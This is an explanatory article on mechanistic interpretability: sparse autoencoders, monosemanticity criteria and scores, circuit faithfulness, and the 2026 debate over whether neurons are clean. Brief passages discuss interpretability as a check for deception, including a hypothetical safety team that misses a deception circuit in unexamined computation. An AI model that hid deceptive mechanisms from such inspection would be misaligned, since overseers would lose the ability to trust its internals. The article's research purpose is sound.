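# Monosemanticity scores and circuit size as measures of how well a neural network is understood

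## Features, circuits and the numbers attached to them

Mechanistic interpretability is the field of AI research that explains the behaviour of neural networks by examining their internal computations. Developers choose a network's architecture, data and training procedure, but training determines what the network computes. Researchers therefore look for parts of a trained network that have a meaning a person can state (features), and for groups of connected parts that perform a task (circuits). They usually attach numbers to what they find. A *monosemanticity score* is any number meant to measure how close a feature comes to having one meaning. *Circuit size* is the number of parts or connections in a circuit. Other numbers measure how much of the network's behaviour a circuit reproduces, or how well a written description predicts when a feature is active.

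### Neurons and the residual stream

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the *residual stream*. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a sum:

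$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the encoding of the input, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ are the vectors that the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP) add in layer $k$. Attention heads move information from one position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by a matrix of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by another matrix to get the vector it adds to the stream. After the last layer, the stream determines a score, or *logit*, for every possible next token.

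The hidden units in the middle of the MLP are called *neurons*, and each has a single activation value for each input position. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron represents. The residual stream has no favoured axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues explain in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that one could rotate the whole space, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but has different coordinates. Researchers therefore look for meaning in the stream's directions, which are weighted combinations of coordinates.

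A *feature* is a candidate unit of meaning inside a model. It may be a neuron, a direction in activation space, or one unit of a sparse autoencoder, which is a tool for finding such directions. Usage in the literature is even looser. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

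Many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. A *monosemantic* neuron has one meaning, though researchers disagree about what should count as a single meaning.

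The usual explanation is the *superposition hypothesis*, which says that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Features whose directions overlap interfere with each other, so when one is active, the others appear slightly active too. If each feature is active only rarely, these clashes are rare and the network can filter out most of the noise.

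Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a small network trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important on perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

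For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give a counterexample. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common inputs A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and assigns equal probability to three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always assigns equal probability to two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even without superposition. The research note *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes other ways this can happen, including features that are perpendicular to each other but do not line up with the neurons.

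### Sparse autoencoders and the pursuit of monosemanticity

If features are directions spread across many neurons, it may be possible to recover them. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list of unit activations $f_i$, and its decoder tries to get $x$ back:

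$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = c + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The weights $w_i$ and $b_i$ determine when unit $i$ is active, $d_i$ is the direction that the unit stands for, and $c$ is a constant vector. In the standard version, training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

The squared distance is the *reconstruction error*. The sum is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most unit activations to zero, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the reconstruction error. Researchers want to keep the number of active units small, but a count has no slope for gradient descent, the usual training method, to follow, so they penalise the sum of the activations instead. Some later designs drop the penalty. A Top-k SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ largest unit activations at each position and sets the rest to zero.

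Papers on SAEs usually report both reconstruction quality and the average number of active units. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units. In each, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the units were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The unexplained variance can matter a good deal. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstructions of a 16-million-unit SAE. The altered model predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing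 power.

Monosemanticity became a goal of the field through SAEs. Elhage and colleagues had proposed building models without superposition, extracting the features afterwards, or combining the two. Bricken and colleagues spent considerable time trying to build models without superposition but gave up, partly because of the arithmetic above. In September 2023 *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* reported SAE features that were "more monosemantic than comparable methods". A month later Bricken and colleagues put "monosemanticity" in their title. Their central claim was that an SAE could extract features significantly more monosemantic than neurons, and they studied it mainly on 4,096 features from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues applied the method to a production model in May 2024.

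*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* described its work as a possible step towards "enumerative safety", which means having a complete list of a model's features that could be used to guarantee that the model will not engage in deception or other dangerous behaviour. A reliable measure of monosemanticity would be very useful for this. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric of whether a sparse autoencoder was working but found none satisfactory. They instead read features by hand, checked how often units were active, measured reconstruction error, and tested on toy models whose true features they knew.

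There is now less reason to think that neurons are a poor starting point. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE units, and used them directly to trace circuits.

### Circuits and ablation

A *circuit* is a subgraph of a model's computation that a researcher claims accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Its *nodes* are the components the researcher keeps, and its *edges* are the connections kept between them. The researcher also chooses how fine-grained the nodes are. *Certified Circuits* (2026) lists attention heads, MLP neurons and the channels of an image network as possible nodes.

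Suppose, as an invented example, that a language model has two layers. Layer 1 contains attention heads H1 and H2 and an MLP, M1. Layer 2 contains heads H3 and H4 and an MLP, M2. The task is verb agreement: after "The keys to the cabinet", the model should prefer "are" to "is". Every component can use whatever earlier components added to the residual stream, which makes 26 possible connections among the input, the six components and the output. A researcher proposes that M1 marks "keys" as plural, H3 copies the mark to the last position, and M2 turns it into a higher logit for "are". H3 also affects the output a little by itself. This circuit keeps three of the six components and five of the 26 edges: input to M1, M1 to H3, H3 to M2, H3 to output, and M2 to output. (Other counting rules would give other totals, for example by treating the input and output as nodes.)

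*Ablation* means replacing a component's activation with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what changes. Suppose the full model gives "are" a logit 4.0 higher than "is". Replacing H3's activation with its average over many prompts reduces the gap to 0.5. Replacing it with its value from "The key to the cabinet" changes the gap to −3.0, so "is" now has the higher logit. Both results show that H3 matters here, but the size of the effect depends on the replacement. The researcher can also keep the circuit and ablate everything else. If the gap is then 3.6, the circuit reproduces 90% of the original gap. This percentage is the simplest measure of *faithfulness*, which is how closely a circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated.

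A weak effect is harder to interpret. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when researchers ablate attention heads, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. A small effect therefore does not show that the ablated head contributed nothing.

### Three kinds of claim

Researchers usually support the claim that a feature represents X with a monosemanticity score, computed from the feature's activations, or an *automated interpretability score*, which measures how well a written description (generally from a language model) predicts when the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues found an SAE feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. When they ablated the feature, the model's predictions of Arabic text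 got worse. The ablation is evidence that the model uses the feature, which the percentages can't show, because information can be present in a network's activations without affecting its output, a distinction that Hu and colleagues stress.

The label can also be wrong when the score is good. For example, an SAE unit on the output of M1 might be active on "keys", "dogs" and "houses". The labels "plural noun" and "word ending in s" both fit, and only inputs such as "children" and "bus" would distinguish them.

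**"This circuit computes Y."** Researchers support this kind of claim with the number of nodes or edges, the circuit's faithfulness, and the effects of ablating single components. Hu and colleagues treat whether a component has a causal effect, what operation it performs, and how the operations depend on one another as separate questions. A drop after ablation shows only that the component has a causal effect. In the agreement circuit, H3 might copy the grammatical number of the subject or of the first noun in the sentence. On prompts like "The keys to the cabinet", these are the same noun, so the 90% would be the same in either case. A prompt like "Beside the keys, the cabinet" would distinguish the two possibilities, because the first noun is "keys" and the subject is "cabinet".

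**"This model is understood well enough for purpose Z."** Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. No standard number measures this. Barez and colleagues suggest several partial measures, such as how much of a model's performance survives when reconstructions replace its activations, or how much better people predict its behaviour with an explanation than without one. They also describe how a claim about the whole model can go beyond the evidence. In their example, a safety team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no deception circuit, but the circuit is in the other 70%. They therefore want every such report to state the share examined.

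### Proxy, target and pass mark

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. Templeton and colleagues had no gold standard for the quality of a dictionary, so they chose their SAE settings by the training loss, which they called a useful but imperfect proxy for interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

The proxy becomes an *optimisation target* when a person or a training algorithm changes things to improve it. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In SAE training, for example, halving every unit activation $f_i$ in the formula above and doubling the length of every direction $d_i$ halves the sparsity penalty but leaves the reconstruction and the number of active units unchanged. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the directions or including it in the penalty.

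Other cases are harder to fix. When a dictionary is trained to be sparse, a unit for "begins with e" may stop activating on "elephant" because a separate "elephant" unit already covers that word. This makes the dictionary sparser but gives the first unit a stranger meaning. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that sparsity stops being a good proxy for interpretability if it is optimised hard enough. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) similarly argues that choosing written descriptions of features by their scores favours broad phrases, whether or not they identify the particular feature.

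Anthropic's SoLU, an early attempt to make neurons themselves easier to interpret, had the same ambiguity. It replaced the usual nonlinear function in the MLP and raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%, without reducing performance. But *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a LessWrong summary, warns that the gain may have come from making other features harder to find. More generally, according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), strong selection on a proxy can stay useful, become useless or do harm, depending on whether the proxy's extreme values come mainly from the real goal or from measurement error.

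A *pass mark* is a numeric threshold above or below which people accept an explanation. It can cause trouble even when nobody is optimising for it, because any error in the score affects the decision directly. PISCES, a method Barez and colleagues describe for removing a dangerous concept from a model, uses a pass mark in its first step. It treats every SAE feature whose correlation with the concept exceeds a preset threshold as a feature of that concept, then edits the model's weights to suppress those features. A threshold can also become a target once people know their explanations have to clear it.

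In all three uses, the question is when a good number supports the claim attached to it. For the agreement circuit, 90% is decent evidence that three components are nearly enough to produce "are" on prompts like the ones tested. It isn't evidence that H3 tracks the subject of a sentence, because the score would be the same if H3 didn't.

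## What it can mean for a feature to have one meaning

Much work on sparse autoencoders assumes that each feature has a single meaning, but according to *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, this assumption is hard to state precisely. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, distinguishes five criteria in current research. A researcher may call a unit monosemantic because:

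- it is active on a coherent set of inputs;
- it reliably detects a particular concept;
- a short description in ordinary language covers its behaviour;
- it plays a single causal role in the model's computation;
- it has no smaller components to split it into.

These often go together, but a unit can pass any one of them and fail another.

### How the criteria come apart

To check for coherent inputs, researchers usually collect the inputs on which a feature is most active and ask a person or a language model whether they belong together. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies a similar test to the internal components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Each component has a list of short concepts, which a language model rates from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (one unambiguous meaning). A feature can do well on a test like this without having a causal role in the model. In the verb agreement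 example, M1 might contain a neuron that is active only on plural nouns but that no later component responds to.

Detection instead depends on whether the feature is active when the concept is present. A neuron that is active on "Paris" and "Rome" but on few other capitals has coherent inputs, yet it is a poor detector of capitals. Conversely, a neuron may be a useful sign of a concept and still have incoherent inputs. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* examined several language models and found that even the neurons most salient for one concept respond to others too.

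A feature can have a short description without having a single meaning. "A cat's face or the front of a car" is nine words long and fits the Inception v1 neuron fairly well, but most people would call that two meanings. The length of a description also depends on which concepts people have words for.

A neuron in M2 could have a single causal role without coherent inputs if it raised the logit for "are" both after plural subjects and after "you". Those inputs have little in common except that "are" tends to follow them, which really describes the neuron's effect.

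A unit that is never active at all passes the splitting criterion trivially, even though it has no causal role and detects nothing. Splitting it can't improve anyone's explanation of the model. Most units in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained were never active in their sample.

### Which criteria define monosemanticity

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* argues that much of the disagreement in the literature comes from treating all five criteria as rival definitions. Some criteria provide only inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic, and others describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. (Coherent inputs and reliable detection fit most naturally in the first group, and a short description in the second.) On this view, only two conditions define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to exactly one variable that causally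 affects what the model computes, and splitting the unit must not give a better explanation at the chosen level of detail.

The examples above mostly support this. It would be odd to say that a neuron means "plural" in a model that never uses it. A model's variables need not be ones that English can name in a few words, so a unit with a long description might still have exactly one role. The definition also needs both of its conditions. Requiring a causal role excludes the unit that is never active. Without the condition on splitting, every neuron would pass, because "changes the logits" is a single role if one describes roles broadly enough.

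The "chosen level of detail" is a harder problem, because whether a feature is monosemantic can depend on it. The "are" neuron is monosemantic if the question is which word the model will produce, since it then corresponds to one variable, but polysemantic if the question is why, since it then corresponds to at least two. This is reasonable, but a claim of monosemanticity is incomplete until the researcher states the level of detail. A researcher could also raise the share of monosemantic features in a model just by choosing a coarser level after seeing the data.

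The two conditions can also conflict. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* found that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes in the same neuron, with little overlap. Suppose a neuron's activations fall between 1 and 2 on legal text and between 5 and 6 on recipes. Splitting them into two ranges improves the explanation, so the neuron fails the splitting condition. But an MLP neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation, so it seems to have one causal role. Whether it does depends on whether later layers treat small and large additions differently, which researchers would have to test by intervening on the neuron.

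A purely causal definition also faces an objection from philosophy, because it leaves out what the unit responds to. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) draws on the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who required a concept's internal representation to respond to features of the outside world as well as cause behaviour. A neuron that always promotes "are" but is active at random has a single effect, and no split would help explain it, yet it doesn't seem to mean anything. A defender could reply that a causally relevant variable has to track something in the input. That seems right, but it moves part of the evidence about inputs back into the definition.

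*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) connects inputs and causal role more tightly, with a condition called causal systematicity. All inputs with the same meaning must pass through one common causal factor, so that intervening on it affects all the corresponding outputs. For instance, all inputs about the Eiffel Tower would have to engage the same factor. This is stricter than requiring a single causal role, because a neuron could have one role and still be one of many neurons that the model uses for facts about the tower.

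Someone also has to measure whether a split improves the explanation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) offers one way, which is to measure how much better one explanation, at a stated level of detail, predicts a feature's activations on new inputs than an uninformative guess does. This makes the test depend on inputs again. Beating an uninformative guess is also a weak requirement on its own, because "cat faces" would meet it for the Inception v1 neuron while missing the cars.

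### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The choice of criterion mattered a great deal in late 2026, when several researchers argued that neurons are much closer to monosemantic than the field had believed. The earlier view was based largely on the inputs that activate each neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, instead examined what each neuron contributes to the model's output.

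Many current models, including the Llama and Qwen models in this dispute, use a kind of neuron called SwiGLU, which takes two readings of the residual stream vector $x$ and multiplies them:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The first factor works as a gate, since it is close to zero when $g \cdot x$ is strongly negative. The second can have either sign, so the activation $a$ can be large and positive or large and negative. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector, so its output is always a multiple of $w$, positive or negative, whatever input activates it.

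To find out what $w$ means, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to read out, at an intermediate layer, the concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect a later one. The J-lens averages these matrices over many token positions to get one matrix for each layer. That matrix translates a vector in the stream into the words it makes more likely. Shone and Dunlap then tested their readings by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers.

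They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

One of their examples is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It adds "John" both when the prompt is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. (It does this with negative activations, so the vector it adds is $-w$.) An automated description of when the neuron is active, of the kind that much earlier work relied on, does not mention John. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs, but its output has the single meaning "John".

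The 1% figure counts cases in which a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time. It doesn't count a neuron that adds one concept for several unrelated reasons, so it supports a much narrower claim than "99% of neurons are monosemantic". The result still isn't trivial, because if networks scattered features across neurons arbitrarily, we would expect many output vectors to be mixtures.

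The figure also depends on the lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some token positions contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the J-lens average, and they propose a version that mostly discards those gradients. Noise could hide a second concept or produce a spurious one. A lens that translates vectors into words may also be less suited to contributions that other components use, such as the plural mark that H3 copies in the agreement circuit.

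In Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This is roughly what one would expect if neurons are cleaner on the output side, since steering depends on what a neuron adds and detection on what makes it active. There are other possible explanations, such as the advantage that labels give a classifier. Incoherent inputs like those of the "John" neuron would be a defect in a neuron used to detect dangerous requests.

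### Goodfire's case for clean neurons

A month earlier, in October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that the field had misread some of the standard examples of polysemantic neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped discover those examples and describes the essay as informal and a working hypothesis.

From preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron *poles* have one main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. About 7% have two related jobs, and about 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that does one thing when positive and another when negative counts as two units. In the workshop paper's terms, Cammarata made one useful split before counting. If every neuron has two poles,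 the estimate implies that between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs may differ.

Earlier figures were far lower. According to Cammarata, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 on their rubric for human raters, and a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, but the improvement is hard to read as a trend because the criterion has changed too.

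Whether a feature has one meaning depends partly on which inputs count as related. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final inputs might call this two meanings. Cammarata calls the pattern *recursive generalization* and treats the later uses as extensions of a single function.

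Another change is to look at what the model is about to output. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions, but it was often detecting that "boat" would come next. The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text. Shone and Dunlap similarly shifted their attention from inputs to outputs.

The number also depends on thresholds, as Cammarata acknowledges. Counting weaker activations tends to bring in more related things. The Trump neuron, for example, is weakly active on MAGA hats and on people connected with Trump. In the small samples Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures, judging by their strong activations, but that is an easier standard to meet than having a single function. Cammarata warns against optimising any single "cleanliness" score or adhering to it too strictly.

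This approach is risky because a determined person can find a connection between almost any two things. Cammarata now thinks that the Inception v1 neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. That would give the neuron one meaning, and researchers could check by showing it V shapes that belong to neither. Correctly predicting its response to these new shapes would support the explanation much more than fitting the cases already observed.

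The essay has firmer evidence about Inception v1 as a whole. Almost no neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. If the network had mixed unrelated concepts because it lacked room, these improvements should not have helped so much.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) followed in November as a technical companion to the essay. It reports three sets of tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each layer of this mixture-of-experts model contains many separate MLPs ("experts"), and a router sends each token to a few of them.

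When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of the expert neuron activations on each pass through the model, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. This sparsity isn't one of the five criteria, but it helps to justify judging neurons by their strong activations. However, the loss is an average, so a rare behaviour that relied on weak activations could disappear without raising it much.

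The second set comes closest to the single-causal-role criterion. For each neuron, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into *modes*. Most neurons had only one mode or one that was far more important than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes.

Any method that sorts things into groups may find only a few, so the paper includes baselines that replace neurons with random directions. Having few modes is evidence about neurons only to the extent that random directions have more modes, or less tidy ones.

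The third set tests written descriptions produced by AI agents. Given a description, a judge model could tell text on which the neuron is active from random text with 95% accuracy. For high activations, a simulation based on the description recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. The simulation result is the most informative. Random text is an easy comparison, because a description like "places in the American West" would separate Colorado passages from most random text without being right. Finding one very strong trigger also doesn't rule out a second, unrelated one.

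Tigges and colleagues draw a more modest conclusion than the title of Cammarata's essay suggests. They say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that they have shown that a neuron's important activations serve a small set of functions.

### Objections to the neuron results

Several researchers responded to Cammarata's essay in an MIT Technology Review article of 19 October 2026, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it does not make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a leading model's internals that anyone understands at below 0.01%, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a significant update on the state of interpretability.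 Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

The companion paper, published three weeks later, partly answers Potts's charge that the essay was a hunch, but Hilton's objection still stands. Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Someone could know the job of every neuron in M1 and M2 without knowing whether H3 copies the number of the subject or of the first noun. A model's behaviour comes from the interaction of many such parts, and a count of neurons with one job is a poor measure of how much of that interaction anyone can follow.

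*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result independently by applying the same 2.9% limit on added loss to 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In each of the four families of ordinary models (those that are not mixture-of-experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the larger model has 36 times as many neurons. The number probably matters more than the share to someone who wants to understand what a model is doing on a given token.

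inneratom-ai also found that the 92.2% figure depends on what one counts. Goodfire's test left untouched one expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if one ranks all the neurons together. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering method had nearly the same effect. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate directly.

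A feature's apparent meaning may also depend on which text researchers use to study it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) accepts much of Goodfire's work but points out that one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate harmful behaviour in untested situations. A neuron with one role on ordinary text could have another on unusual prompts. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

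## Scores computed from a feature's activations

Cammarata's 90% figure depends on a person judging what each neuron does, which isn't feasible for the millions of units in a large SAE. Several groups have therefore proposed formulas for computing a score from a feature's activations.

Monosemanticity is easy to score if researchers already know what the features are. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) does this for toy networks by switching on one input feature at a time and dividing a neuron's strongest response by the sum of its positive responses. A neuron that responds with 3 to one feature and 1 to another scores 0.75, and a neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1. Nobody has a list of the features for a real model, so the newer scores instead use another network's measure of which inputs are alike, the other units of the same SAE, or concepts that people have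 labelled.

### The MonoSemanticity score

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, start from coherent inputs. If a unit has one meaning, the images that activate it should resemble each other. They record the unit's activation on every image in a large set and rescale these activations so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. A separate network, the *encoder*, turns each image into a vector. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The MonoSemanticity score is the average similarity over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of its two rescaled activations $\tilde a_n$ and $\tilde a_m$:

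$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde a_n \tilde a_m}$$

Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on each of two pictures of dogs and 0.5 on a picture of a car. The encoder gives the two dogs a similarity of 0.9, and the car a similarity of 0.3 to each dog. The pair of dogs has weight 1 and the other two pairs have weight 0.5, so the score is

$$\frac{1 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = \frac{1.2}{2} = 0.6$$

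A different encoder might give 0.95 for the dogs and 0.8 for the car with each dog. The score would then be 0.875, although the unit has not changed.

The result also depends on both normalisations, rescaling the activations and dividing by the total weight. The calculation assumes that the set also contains images on which the unit is inactive, which get weight 0 and drop out of both sums. If the three pictures were the whole set, the car would have the lowest activation, so rescaling would turn its 0.5 into 0 and the score would be 0.9. The published version of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the total weight, but the formula in the preprint divides by the number of pairs. For the three pictures plus one inactive image, the preprint's formula gives 0.2, and every further inactive image lowers the score.

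To compare the score with human judgement, Pach and colleagues showed people the 16 most strongly activating images for each of two units and asked which set looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". They ran 1,000 such comparisons with 71 people on Mechanical Turk, collecting three answers per comparison. The majority chose the unit with the higher score in 82.8% of comparisons. Agreement was 56.6%, little better than guessing, when the scores differed by less than 0.1, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

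This is good evidence that large differences in the score reflect differences people can see. But people judged only how similar the images looked, so the study mainly confirms that the encoder's measure of similarity matches theirs. The study also covered only the strongest activations, whereas the score uses all of them.

### What the score found in SAEs

Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on several image models, mainly CLIP, and used DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, as the encoder. In CLIP's last layer, the best of the original coordinates scored 0.01. The best unit in an SAE no wider than the layer scored 0.57 or 0.82, depending on the type of SAE, and the best unit in an SAE 64 times as wide as the layer scored 1.00.

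The average scores are much lower. For the better of the two types, the appendix to the preprint gives a mean of 0.16 at the original width, 0.23 at four times the width and 0.13 at 64 times. The maximum is a poor summary of a wide SAE. If a unit is active on only two images, its score is the similarity of that pair, and among the 49,152 units of the widest SAE here, some of those pairs may be near duplicates. The lowest scores in the widest SAEs are about −0.1, well below the average for random pairs, which also suggests that some scores come from very few images.

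Stricter sparsity raised the average score but made the reconstruction worse. With one active unit per image, the mean score was 0.37 and the SAE explained 31.3% of the variance in the activations. With 50 active units, the mean score was 0.07 and the SAE explained 74.9% of the variance.

The comparison with the original model is weaker than it looks because Pach and colleagues use "original neurons" to mean coordinates of CLIP's residual stream or of its final output. The residual stream has no favoured axes, so there was little reason to expect its coordinates to have meanings. The comparison also provides no evidence about the MLP neurons in the dispute of late 2026.

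The other reason is that the formula works badly on dense activations. An SAE unit is inactive on most images, so rescaling leaves those images at 0. An ordinary coordinate takes positive and negative values, and rescaling turns a typical value near zero into about 0.5. Suppose a coordinate has a rescaled activation of 1 on 100 pictures of koalas and 0.5 on 49,900 other images. The pairs of koalas then carry less than 0.002% of the total weight, and the score is almost exactly the average similarity of random images. Consistent with this, the original coordinates in CLIP's last layer have a mean score of 0.0135 with a standard deviation of only 0.0002. Rescaling also gives the most negative activation a weight of 0, so if a neuron represents one concept with positive activations and another with negative ones, the second concept would count for almost nothing in its score.

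A high score doesn't guarantee that a unit has a precise effect on the model's output either. Pach and colleagues inserted an SAE into the image encoder of LLaVA, a language model that accepts pictures, and changed single units to see how the answers changed. Raising the activation of a "pencil" unit gradually turned a love poem into text about pencils. But a golden retriever unit could trigger any dog-related output, and some units that detected features well had no clear effect on the output.

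### How the encoder inflates the score

Encoders differ in how similar they make unrelated images. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) found that the average similarity between images was 0.07 in DINOv3, 0.33 in BLIP2 and 0.52 in CLIP. CLIP's vectors cluster around a common direction (*anisotropy*). A unit that is active on random images would therefore score about 0.5 with CLIP as the encoder and about 0.07 with DINOv3. When Filus and Pokuciński computed MonoSemanticity scores with each model as the encoder, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

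The appendix to the preprint shows the same effect for a fixed set of features. The original coordinates of CLIP's last layer have an average score of 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder and 0.48 with a smaller CLIP model. For an SAE four times as wide as the layer, the averages are 0.23 and 0.62.

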